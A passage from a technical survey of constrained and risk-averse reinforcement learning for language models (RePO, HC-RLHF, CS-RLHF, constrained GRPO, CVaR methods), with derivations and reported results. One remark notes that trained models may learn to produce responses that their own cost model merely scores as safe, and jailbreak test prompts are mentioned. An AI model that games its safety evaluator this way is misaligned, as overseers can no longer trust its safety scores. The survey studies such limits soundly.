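Safe responses now count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. In the example with 99 responses at −1 and one at +50, the average of C⁺ is 0.5, which still shows the violation. The average of C⁺ is zero only if the model never gives a response with a positive cost, so requiring a zero average restores the strict form of the constraint.

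In practice, RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains on the safe responses to maximize reward alone, and on the unsafe ones to maximize (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), again scaling by 1 + λ. It then adds a multiple of the average C⁺ to λ. Since C⁺ cannot be negative, λ never falls, as with the zero limits in robotics. Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a growing penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier, and cap it.

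They trained Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama 3.2-3B with both methods. The table gives the change in average helpfulness score, the average cost, and the share of responses rated safe by the cost model and, on a different set of prompts, by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
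| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF training, Alpaca-7B's responses had an average cost far below zero, but 9.4% of them still had a cost above zero, which counts as unsafe. RePO lowered the average only slightly more but cut the unsafe share to 3.9%. The same cost model supplied the training signal and scored the test, so the models may have learned to produce responses that this particular cost model scores as safe. GPT-4 rated many more responses unsafe but ranked the methods in the same order.

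RePO thus aims to keep the cost of each response at or below zero, but during training it controls the average excess above zero. This excess is not guaranteed to reach zero, because λ has a ceiling and training uses only samples. A small average excess limits how often large violations occur. If it is 0.05, for example, at most 1% of responses can have a cost of 5 or more. However, the method does not specifically target the worst cases, because one response in 1,000 with a cost of 50 adds as much to the average excess as one in ten with a cost of 0.5.

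### A statistical test of the limit

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that it estimates the average cost from samples, so a model may appear to meet the limit when it does not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which works in three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
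2. Train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit, which leaves a margin for sampling error.
3. Measure the costs of the trained model's responses on the m test prompts, and release the model only if

mean + t · s/√m ≤ d,

where s is the standard deviation of the measured costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the procedure returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep the earlier model.

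The value of t depends on a chosen error probability δ. The probability that the training procedure returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is guaranteed to be at most δ. This is not the chance that the model gives a harmful response, and the test still measures only average cost. The model with one response in 100 at +50 has a standard deviation of about 5.1. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on its average cost is about −0.39, so it would pass a test with a limit of zero. The pessimistic training limit discourages a wide spread of costs, but unusually safe responses also widen the spread.

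Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. In single runs with Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's responses for harmlessness on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

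The guarantee holds only if users send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test, so it does not cover attackers who adapt. The average of the test costs must also be close to normally distributed, and rare, extreme costs can prevent this. If one response in 10,000 had a cost of 50,000 and the others −1, the true average would be about +4. A test set of 4,000 responses would include no high-cost responses 67% of the time, and the model would then pass. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs no normal distribution, provided that the costs have known bounds.

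The meaning of the limit is less clear in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms. Adding the same number to every cost leaves the rankings unchanged, so this loss does not make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticise the use of rankings to train Safe RLHF's cost model, and remove them. A prompt with k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, and each comparison between two harmless responses pushes up the cost of one of them. Pandit and colleagues construct a case with five responses in which this raises the cost of a harmless response above zero, the threshold for unsafe. They also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. It rated a reply as unsafe even though the reply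 refused to help obtain secret government data, apparently because the reply called the plan dangerous and unethical.

CS-RLHF uses a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier was tested on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones containing sensitive words. On responses from the Safe RLHF model, the new classifier scored 0.91, human judges 0.89, and the old cost model 0.07. The classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, so its average is roughly a predicted rate of harmful responses. Safe responses can no longer pull the average cost below zero, but even the worst possible response has a cost of at most 1.

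CS-RLHF replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed λ and maximises

E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0).

CS-RLHF's objective resembles RePO's but applies the operations in a different order. RePO sets each response's negative costs to zero before averaging, while CS-RLHF averages first, so safe responses can still offset a dangerous one. With the signed costs of the earlier example and a limit of zero, CS-RLHF's penalty would be zero and RePO's would be 0.5λ. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety on average, not for each sample. They consider a limit on every response too brittle because the worst violation would dominate training.

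The "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem about the best policy under this objective. That policy must score at least as well as the best policy that respects the limit, which incurs no penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its advantage in average reward over that policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the advantage is at most R_max, so the average cost exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. If rewards lie between -R_max and R_max, the bound doubles. A large enough λ makes the excess as small as desired. However, the reported models have no numerical certificate, because Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ in their experiments without calculating R_max, and training does not necessarily find the best policy.

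The CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF models were each tested on 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. CS-RLHF's own cost model scored 106 of the CS-RLHF model's responses as safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF model's. Human judges saw a smaller difference on a broader set of 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half, they preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness in 59% of comparisons and for helpfulness in 54%.

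### Limits without a separate reward model

Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model besides the language model. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) build on direct preference optimisation to reduce the number of models to train from three to two. They first state the strict constraint, but limit the average cost instead because they consider the strict version hard to solve with neural networks.

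Their method starts by training a model π_r on the helpfulness preferences alone. For the ideal policy π with a price λ on cost, the mathematics of the KL penalty then gives

C(x, y) = (β/λ) · [log π_r(y|x) − log π(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Thus, the less likely π makes a response compared with the purely helpful model, the higher the response's implied cost. The method adjusts π until these implied costs predict which of two responses annotators judged more harmful. The prompt term cancels in each comparison, so the method needs no separate cost model. People label samples from the current model as safe or unsafe to estimate its average cost, and λ rises if the estimate is above the limit.

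Du and colleagues prove that the excess average cost approaches zero with enough iterations, labels and preference data. The proof applies to a policy drawn at random from all those that training produced, so it does not guarantee the result for the final policy. The same gap appeared when the Lagrangian method alternated between policies A and B. The error bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs. That number is extremely large for ordinary text, so the theorem shows that the method is sound in principle but gives no useful figure for an actual model.

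In their experiments, Du and colleagues either fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4 or adjusted it with a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The final Safe RLHF model still performed better on the Safe RLHF test prompts, but the fixed-λ version needed much less memory and trained on a single GPU.

A model can meet a limit on average cost even if many of its responses exceed that limit. In an earlier variant, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*) used trained reward and cost models to relabel preference pairs according to reward minus λ times cost, and then applied direct preference optimisation. With a cost limit of zero, they named λ = 0.4 as the best setting because it gave the highest reward within the limit. That model's responses had an average cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70. If the costs were normally distributed with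 that standard deviation, almost half of the responses would exceed the limit. At λ = 1, the average cost was −9.47 and the spread ±12.41, but the model was less helpful.

The same limit can also work without further training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a frozen language model generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. A binary search on a small set of prompts finds λ. The search works because, with a KL penalty in the objective, the ideal policy changes gradually as λ rises, without the sudden switch between A and B, and its average cost never increases. The limit still applies to expected cost, so a policy can meet it while occasionally producing a very harmful response, if most of its other responses are safe.

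### Constrained GRPO

The methods so far use PPO, simpler policy gradients or preference optimisation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds expected-cost limits to GRPO. Each cost is an indicator, equal to 1 if a response or trajectory violates a rule and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.01 allows at most 1% of trajectories to break the rule. All violations of a rule again count the same.

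GRPO's normalisation complicates the use of a multiplier. The obvious approach is to combine reward and cost into one score, S = λ_R R − λC, and then standardise S within the group, as GRPO does with an ordinary score. Girgis and colleagues show that the weight on the standardised cost is then not λ but

λ · (standard deviation of C)/(standard deviation of S).

Suppose that λ_R and λ are both 0.5, that rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 10 and costs have one of 0.3, and that the two are uncorrelated. The effective weight is then about 1 on the reward and 0.03 on the cost, so the learned λ is not the weight that the cost receives in the policy update. Changing λ also changes the standard deviation of S, which changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint.

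Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so the weights are exactly the multipliers. One experiment used a small grid world with lava and a battery that could run low, and limited each kind of violation to 1%. When the reward and costs were combined before standardising, violations fell almost to zero early on, and the effective weights fluctuated and sometimes reversed the order of importance. Separate standardisation made learning steadier and let violations rise towards the permitted rate.

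A harder test used a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan routes in driving scenes. The limits required it to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay in the drivable area and keep to the correct direction in 99% of cases each. The table shows the shares of scenes without a violation for two of these rules, along with the benchmark's overall score, in the first stage of the test:

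| Method | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 |

Separate standardisation gave the best overall score, but no method reached 99% on either rule in the table. PPO with multipliers caused the fewest collisions, and it had the higher overall score in the second stage, where the model had to recover from unusual situations. Girgis and colleagues also applied their method to school mathematics, with constraints on correct answers and valid format. Separate standardisation gave more correct answers than combining first at all three model sizes tested.

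### How standardisation removes severity

Separate standardisation repairs the price of a violation but not the loss of information about its size, which the earlier example with 64 answers illustrated. A short derivation gives the general rule. Take a group of G responses in which G − 1 have the same score a and one has the score a − L, where L > 0 is the extra loss from a disaster. The group's mean is a − L/G. The bad response lies L(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others lies L/G above it. The variance is therefore

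(1/G) · [L²(G − 1)²/G² + (G − 1)L²/G²] = L²(G − 1)/G²,

and the standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the bad response's deviation by this gives

−[L(G − 1)/G] / [L√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1).

L cancels, so in a group of 16 the bad response always gets an advantage of −3.87 and each other response gets +0.26. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G. The bad response's advantage is then −3.75, again regardless of L.

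If the other responses' scores differ, severity affects the advantage, but only up to a point. Suppose the other 15 scores have a standard deviation of 1. A response 1 point below their mean gets an advantage of −0.94, one 10 points below gets −3.60, and one 100 or 1,000 points below gets −3.87. A large loss also shrinks the standardised differences between the other responses, so the policy learns little from that group about which of them was better.

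The same derivation applies to a multiplier λ. If reward and cost are combined before standardisation and the 15 safe responses have equal scores, raising λ tenfold multiplies L by ten and leaves the advantage at −3.87. If they are standardised separately, the violation contributes −3.87λ, so raising λ has an effect, but the size of the cost still cancels out. With graded costs in place of indicators, severity could influence training through the update of λ, which uses the average cost before standardisation, but a higher λ increases the penalty for minor and severe violations alike. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve severity in the advantage, since the bad response's advantage would be −L(G − 1)/G. However, a single extreme score could then produce a very large update, which the division normally prevents.

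## Conditional value-at-risk and other measures of the bad tail

A limit on expected cost cannot distinguish frequent small harms from a rare catastrophe if both have the same mean. Two measures from finance, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk, describe the bad tail of the return distribution. Both use a risk level α, the fraction of outcomes counted as the bad tail.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the worst α fraction of outcomes. Formally, VaR_α(R) is the largest z for which Pr(R < z) ≤ α. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return within that fraction:

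CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(R) dβ.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return.

For policy B, with its one-in-a-thousand disaster, set α = 0.01. Of 10,000 episodes, the worst 100 contain on average ten disasters at −1,000 and 90 ordinary returns of 11.2, so

CVaR = (10 × (−1,000) + 90 × 11.2)/100 = −89.92.

Policy A always returns 10, so its CVaR is 10. Policy B has a higher mean but a much lower CVaR, and A's CVaR remains higher at every risk level below about 0.84.

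B has the better VaR. Its disasters make up only a tenth of the worst 1% of returns, so the return at the edge of that 1% is 11.2. B's VaR would still be 11.2 if each disaster lost a million points, whereas its CVaR would fall to about −100,000. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, prefer CVaR because VaR does not account for returns beyond the chosen quantile.

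Many papers describe CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions, but for B it would include every episode and give 10.19, a problem the integral avoids.

### Two equivalent formulas

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the solution of a simple maximisation:

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[(y − R)⁺] },

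where (x)⁺ means max(x, 0). The number y acts as a target, and the second term penalises returns that fall short of it. For B at α = 0.01, a target of 10 gives −91, a target of 11.2 gives −89.92 and a target of 12 gives −169.12. The maximum is at y = VaR. For a fixed y, only an ordinary expectation remains to be optimised, and several algorithms exploit this.

The other formula treats CVaR as a worst-case mean. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) writes it as the lowest mean that an imaginary opponent can produce by changing the probabilities, if no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.01 the opponent can raise the probability of B's disaster from 0.001 to 0.1, which makes the mean 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 11.2 = −89.92, as before. Maximising CVaR at this level therefore also protects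 against a disaster whose probability has been underestimated by up to a factor of 100, but not against one that has probability zero in the model of the environment.

### Coherent, spectral and exponential measures

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). Stated for returns, they are:

- If one return is never lower than another, its value is not lower either.
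- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the value.
- Doubling every return doubles the value.
- The value of two positions held together is at least the sum of their separate values, so that diversification never looks harmful.

CVaR meets all four, but VaR violates the last. Suppose two independent bets each lose 1,000 with probability 0.6% and otherwise pay nothing. At α = 0.01, each has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one of them loses is about 1.2%, so together they have a VaR of −1,000. Each has a CVaR of −600, and together they have a CVaR of about −1,004, which is better than the sum of −1,200.

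Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR by taking a weighted average of all quantiles, with weights that never decrease towards the bad end. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean and CVaR as special cases. The mean weights all quantiles equally, while CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to the worst α fraction and zero to the rest. A designer who cares about both the mean and CVaR can put half the weight on each, which gives B a value of about −39.9.

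The exponential criterion is older. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it to Markov decision processes in 1972. In one common form, the agent maximises

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)],

where a larger β means stronger aversion to risk. For small β this is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.19 | B |
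| VaR, α = 0.01 | 10 | 11.2 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 10 | −89.9 | A |
| Exponential, β = 0.0001 | 10 | 10.14 | B |
| Exponential, β = 0.001 | 10 | 9.45 | A |
| Exponential, β = 0.01 | 10 | −313 | A |

The exponential criterion is convenient in sequential problems because the exponential of a sum is a product. Reward already collected multiplies every option by the same factor, so it does not affect the next choice. But β is harder to interpret than "the worst 1%", and its meaning changes with the scale of the reward.

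Lin and colleagues applied the log-expected-exponential form to safety. If an agent can leave a set of safe states by accident, its probability of still being inside after n steps shrinks roughly like exp(λn), with λ at or below zero. For example, when every step has a 0.1% chance of an exit, λ is about −0.001. They proved that λ has the log-expected-exponential form, where the logarithm of the probability of staying safe replaces the reward at each step. Their emergency controller learns to bring λ as close to zero as it can.

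### A plan that looks wrong midway

For average reward, the best plan at the start of an episode is still the best plan halfway through. CVaR lacks this property. Suppose a delivery robot breaks down in 1% of episodes, and earns 10 in all the others. After a breakdown it must choose between two repairs:

- The slow repair always leads to a total return of −50.
- The fast repair leads to −20 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1, a mean of −38.

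At the start, the worst 1% of episodes are exactly those with a breakdown. CVaR at α = 0.01 is therefore −50 with the slow repair and −38 with the fast one, so the best plan is to use the fast repair. After a breakdown, however, CVaR at the same α is −200 under the fast repair, so an agent that recalculates it switches to the slow repair. A risk level of 0.01 at the start corresponds to a risk level of 1, the plain mean, after the breakdown, because the original 1% tail includes every episode with a breakdown.

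One response is to change the objective so that the agent's later choices match its plan. The agent applies a risk measure to the last step, then to the step before it, and so on back to the start. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), only risk measures built this way are time-consistent. With this objective, the robot in the example plans the slow repair and keeps to it. But the resulting number is hard to interpret. Repeated CVaR values the fast repair at −200, an outcome that occurs in one episode in 1,000, because it takes the worst 1% of the worst 1%, and this pessimism compounds over many steps.

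### Adding the accumulated return to the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott (2011) kept the original objective, the CVaR of the whole episode, and added k, the reward collected so far, to the state. For a fixed target y in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the agent has to minimise its expected shortfall below y, E[(y − R)⁺]. With k in the state, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent receives −(y − k)⁺ at the end of the episode and nothing before then. An outer search finds the best y.

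If the target is 10, the robot's expected shortfall after a breakdown is 60 with the slow repair and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 210 = 48 with the fast one. The target does not change during the episode, so the robot carries out its original plan.

The best action in a state can depend on the running total. Suppose the target is 10 and the last choice is between 2 points for certain and an even chance of 0 or 6. An agent that already has 8 points should take the certain 2, which leaves no shortfall. An agent with 0 points should gamble, because its average shortfall is then 7 instead of 8. A policy based only on the current state cannot make both choices, so the best CVaR policy generally depends on history.

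A larger problem is that the running total can take any value, so tracking it gives even a finite decision process a continuous state. The final reward is also sparse, which slows learning.

### An error in a popular shortcut

Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed a more compact alternative in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, which tracks the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, instead of the accumulated return. In the repair example, this number would rise from 0.01 to 1 after the breakdown. Many other researchers adopted the method and believed it found the best policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

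Hau and colleagues proved that the shortcut can fail on any grid. Their counterexample has a single decision and α = 0.5. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 2 the agent receives 10. In state 1 it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Refusing the gamble gives a CVaR of 0 and accepting it gives −14, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the shortcut computes it as 4.

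The error comes from the order of moves in the worst-case formula. The agent should commit to a policy first, and the opponent should then shift probability between the states to hurt it as much as possible. If the agent has refused the gamble, the opponent puts all the weight on state 1. If the agent has accepted, the opponent puts a weight of 0.4 on state 1 and concentrates on the gamble's losses. The shortcut reverses the order and lets the agent respond to the opponent's choice. The agent can then accept the gamble when state 1 has all the weight, where the gamble's mean is 40, and refuse it when state 1 has a weight of 0.4. The worst weight for such an agent is 0.6, which yields 4, but no actual policy can react this way.

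The shortcut still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, which may be why the error lasted for years. VaR also has a valid decomposition by risk level, because its formula involves two maximisations and their order does not matter. The result does not affect Bäuerle and Ott's method, but it undermines guarantees that later papers had adopted, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

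### The CVaR policy gradient

Most practical work avoids these exact methods and adjusts a policy by trial and error. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a policy gradient for CVaR that works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and sort them by return.
2. Take the return at position αN from the bottom, rounded up, as an estimate q of the VaR.
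3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. For each remaining episode, multiply R − q by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. Add up the results and divide by αN.

The factor R − q is never positive, so the algorithm makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, most strongly where the return was lowest, and never directly reinforces a good episode.

The CVaR policy gradient needs the VaR as its baseline, whereas an ordinary policy gradient works with any constant. When the policy changes, the boundary of the worst α fraction of outcomes moves too, and subtracting the VaR accounts for that movement. Tamar and colleagues showed that the error can be arbitrarily large without this subtraction. The estimate is still biased with it, because the VaR is estimated from a finite sample, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. Under smoothness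 conditions, and with slowly growing batches, the method converges to a local optimum.

They tested it on the game Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. Both the ordinary and the CVaR version started from the same partly trained policy, with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. The CVaR policy scored lower on average but higher in its worst 5% of games. The largest difference between the policies was that the CVaR policy avoided creating deep wells, narrow gaps that bring a large score when a piece fills them but raise the stack in the meantime.

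At α = 0.01, the method learns from only four episodes in a batch of 400. Under policy B, 67% of such batches contain no disaster. Every return in those batches is 11.2, so R − q is always zero and the policy does not change. Importance sampling can help by drawing bad episodes more often and reducing their weight to compensate. It more than doubled the speed of convergence in Tetris at α = 0.01, though much rarer events need more elaborate estimation.

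### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more serious problem, in which the algorithm discards the episodes it needs to learn from. In the paper's maze example, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points in total. A short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route has the better mean return, but a longer route around the zone has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

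The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned the long route. At some points in training it took that route in up to half of all episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In the worst episodes, the agent usually wandered about without reaching the guard or the target, and the return was always −32. Because the return R and the 5% quantile q were both −32, the gradient was zero.

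Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat stretch at the bottom of the return distribution a tail barrier. If the worst β fraction of returns are identical and β is larger than α, the probability that training escapes within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and batches of 400, the chance of escape is below one in ten million, even over a million updates. A larger batch makes escape even less likely because it estimates the flat tail more reliably. Earlier convergence proofs assumed continuous returns, which excludes tail barriers, but these barriers are common when rewards take only a few values.

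Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, called CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a soft risk level. It starts at 1, so that the algorithm learns from all episodes, and falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training. The second is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns and produces them more often, for instance by making the guard appear more often. Importance weights correct for this oversampling, and a fifth of the episodes keep the original conditions in case other dangers emerge as the policy improves.

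In the maze, the agent learned to take the long route only when training combined the soft risk level with the sampler. With the soft risk level alone, the agent saw successful episodes but settled on the short route, because it was no longer averse enough to the guard. Training still ignored successful episodes when it used only the sampler.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds. The lead car had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of its 20 decisions, so it braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. Its policy kept a larger distance from the lead car and avoided the rare accidents that the policy trained on average reward had. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than average-reward training even on CVaR, the objective it optimizes. In a third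 test, the agent had to rent servers for an online service with occasional surges in demand. The standard CVaR policy rented eight servers at all times, while CeSoR's rented five and added more during surges.

CeSoR requires at least partial control over the training conditions, such as the guard's behaviour in a simulator or the hours at which a car collects data. The soft risk level does not require this control when used alone, and Chaudhary and colleagues adopted it for language models.

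Newer methods try to learn from every episode without that control. Return capping replaces each return R with min(R, y), where y is the VaR of the best policy. This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, because minimising the shortfall below y is the same as maximising the capped return. After capping, a successful episode still counts as better than a failed one. However, y is usually unknown in advance. Luo and Delage instead add a second gradient for VaR, which the agent can improve from individual steps, unlike CVaR.

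They compared these methods on three tasks, with only 20 episodes per update. In a maze where one square on the short route gave a highly variable reward, the standard CVaR gradient failed at α = 0.1. Return capping reached good returns but did not choose the safe route in every run, whereas Luo and Delage's method learned to choose it quickly and reliably. Their method was also the only one to almost always land a simulated spacecraft on the side without random rewards. These tasks test aversion to frequent, symmetrical noise at risk levels of 0.1 and 0.2. Such noise is much easier to learn about than a disaster that occurs once in a thousand episodes.

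### Learning the whole distribution

An ordinary value function predicts the mean return from each state. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the distribution of returns, Z(s, a), using the relation

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A common version represents the distribution by a list of quantiles and learns them by quantile regression. To learn the 1% quantile, the agent compares its current estimate with each sampled return. If the sample is lower, the estimate moves down by 0.99 of a small step, and if it is higher, the estimate moves up by 0.01 of a step. The movements balance when 1% of samples fall below the estimate.

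Learning quantiles of the return uses all the data and lets the agent calculate CVaR at any level, but its resolution in the tail depends on the number of quantiles. With 50 evenly spaced levels, the lowest is 1%, and policy B's return at that level is 11.2. All 50 estimates would then be 11.2 or close to it, and the learned distribution would not include the disaster.

Learning the distribution of returns does not alone make an agent cautious, since the standard version still chooses the action with the highest mean. The agent could instead choose the action whose predicted return has the highest CVaR, but this recalculates the tail at every step, like the robot that abandons its plan after a breakdown. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik in which this rule achieves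 neither the best CVaR for the whole episode nor the best recursive CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues also found that distributional methods for CVaR had limitations similar to those of the policy gradient.

### Can a reward function express aversion to risk?

A designer might hope to avoid special algorithms by choosing a suitable reward and maximising its mean. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this is often impossible if the reward is scalar and Markovian, meaning a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns that two such rewards assign to a trajectory, with the same discount factor γ ≥ 0.5. If G₁ and G₂ rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then

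G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constants a and b > 0. Shifting and rescaling the return do not change an agent's attitude to risk. Economists usually model risk aversion with a curved function of the outcome, such as a logarithm or an exponential, and the theorem implies that no Markovian reward on the same states can produce one. The choice between 2 certain points and a gamble on 0 or 6 illustrates why: the right action depends on the points already collected, which the state does not show.

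The theorem covers fixed functions of the return, and CVaR is not the mean of any such function, but it has a similar problem. Under any reward function, tossing a coin between two policies with the same expected reward gives that same expected reward. If policy C always returns −89.92, which is B's CVaR at α = 0.01, then CVaR ranks B and C equally. But the CVaR of a coin toss between them is about −135, because the worst 1% now consists of B's disasters and C's poor returns. Therefore, no reward function, Markovian or not, can make expected reward rank all policies in the same order as CVaR.

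The opposing view, the reward hypothesis, is that any goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of scalar rewards. This is correct if a goal means one desired policy. Skalse and Abate agree that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markovian reward. For example, the reward could be 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the desired policy. Skalse and Abate also argue that training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

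Supporters of the reward hypothesis can also add the running total of rewards to the state, so that the final reward can be any function of the return R. With the right target y, maximising the mean of −(y − R)⁺ yields the best CVaR policy, although it does not rank the other policies as CVaR would. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, but object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward. This objection is weaker for a running total, which an agent can keep in any environment. It also hardly applies to a language model that writes a single response, because the possible texts form a tree and a developer can apply any function to the final score.

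The remaining disagreement is about which preferences count as goals. Skalse and Abate describe work by Silviu Pitis (2019) and by Michael Bowling and colleagues (2022) that derives a reward function from axioms about preferences. These include the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which imply that a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either. CVaR violates that condition, as B and C show. Someone who thinks rationality requires these axioms can conclude that ranking policies by CVaR is a mistake. But a person with good reason to care about the worst 1% of episodes as a group can reject the axioms for that purpose.

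## Training language models against their worst responses

In risk-averse RLHF, Chaudhary and colleagues optimize the average score of the lowest-scoring responses instead of the average over all responses. Later methods define the worst responses differently or compare whole distributions of cost. Researchers have tried these methods on models with up to eight billion parameters, so this work reaches the third grade of carry-over (published experiments).

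### Shrinking the batch to its worst part

Risk-averse RLHF keeps the reward model, the KL penalty and PPO, but changes which responses PPO learns from. It borrows the soft risk level from Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR, so that the model sees successes before it concentrates on failures:

1. Fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it gives some good responses from the start.
2. In each iteration, draw B prompts, generate one response to each and score the responses.
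3. For the first i₀ iterations, update the model on all B responses.
4. After that, keep only the B₀ lowest-scoring responses, and reduce B₀ at a constant rate until it reaches αB.
5. Hold B₀ at αB for the rest of training.

Suppose training lasts 200 iterations with B = 100, i₀ = 30 and α = 0.2, and B₀ stops shrinking at iteration 190. Iteration 110 then uses the worst 60 responses, and only the last ten or so iterations use the worst 20. In the published tests of different settings, B₀ also kept shrinking until 95% of training was over, so each run used the stated α only near the end.

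Risk-averse RLHF computes its update using PPO's critic, a network that predicts the expected score for each prompt. A response can therefore be among the worst in the batch and still become more likely, for example if it scores −1.5 on a hostile prompt that usually leads to −2. In effect, the method resembles ordinary RLHF on the hardest prompts. Its update differs from the exact CVaR gradient, which never directly reinforces an episode, so the convergence proof for that gradient does not cover it.

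### Results on film reviews and toxic comments

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (six billion). In one task, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue text from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets without toxic language. Public classifiers scored the continuations.

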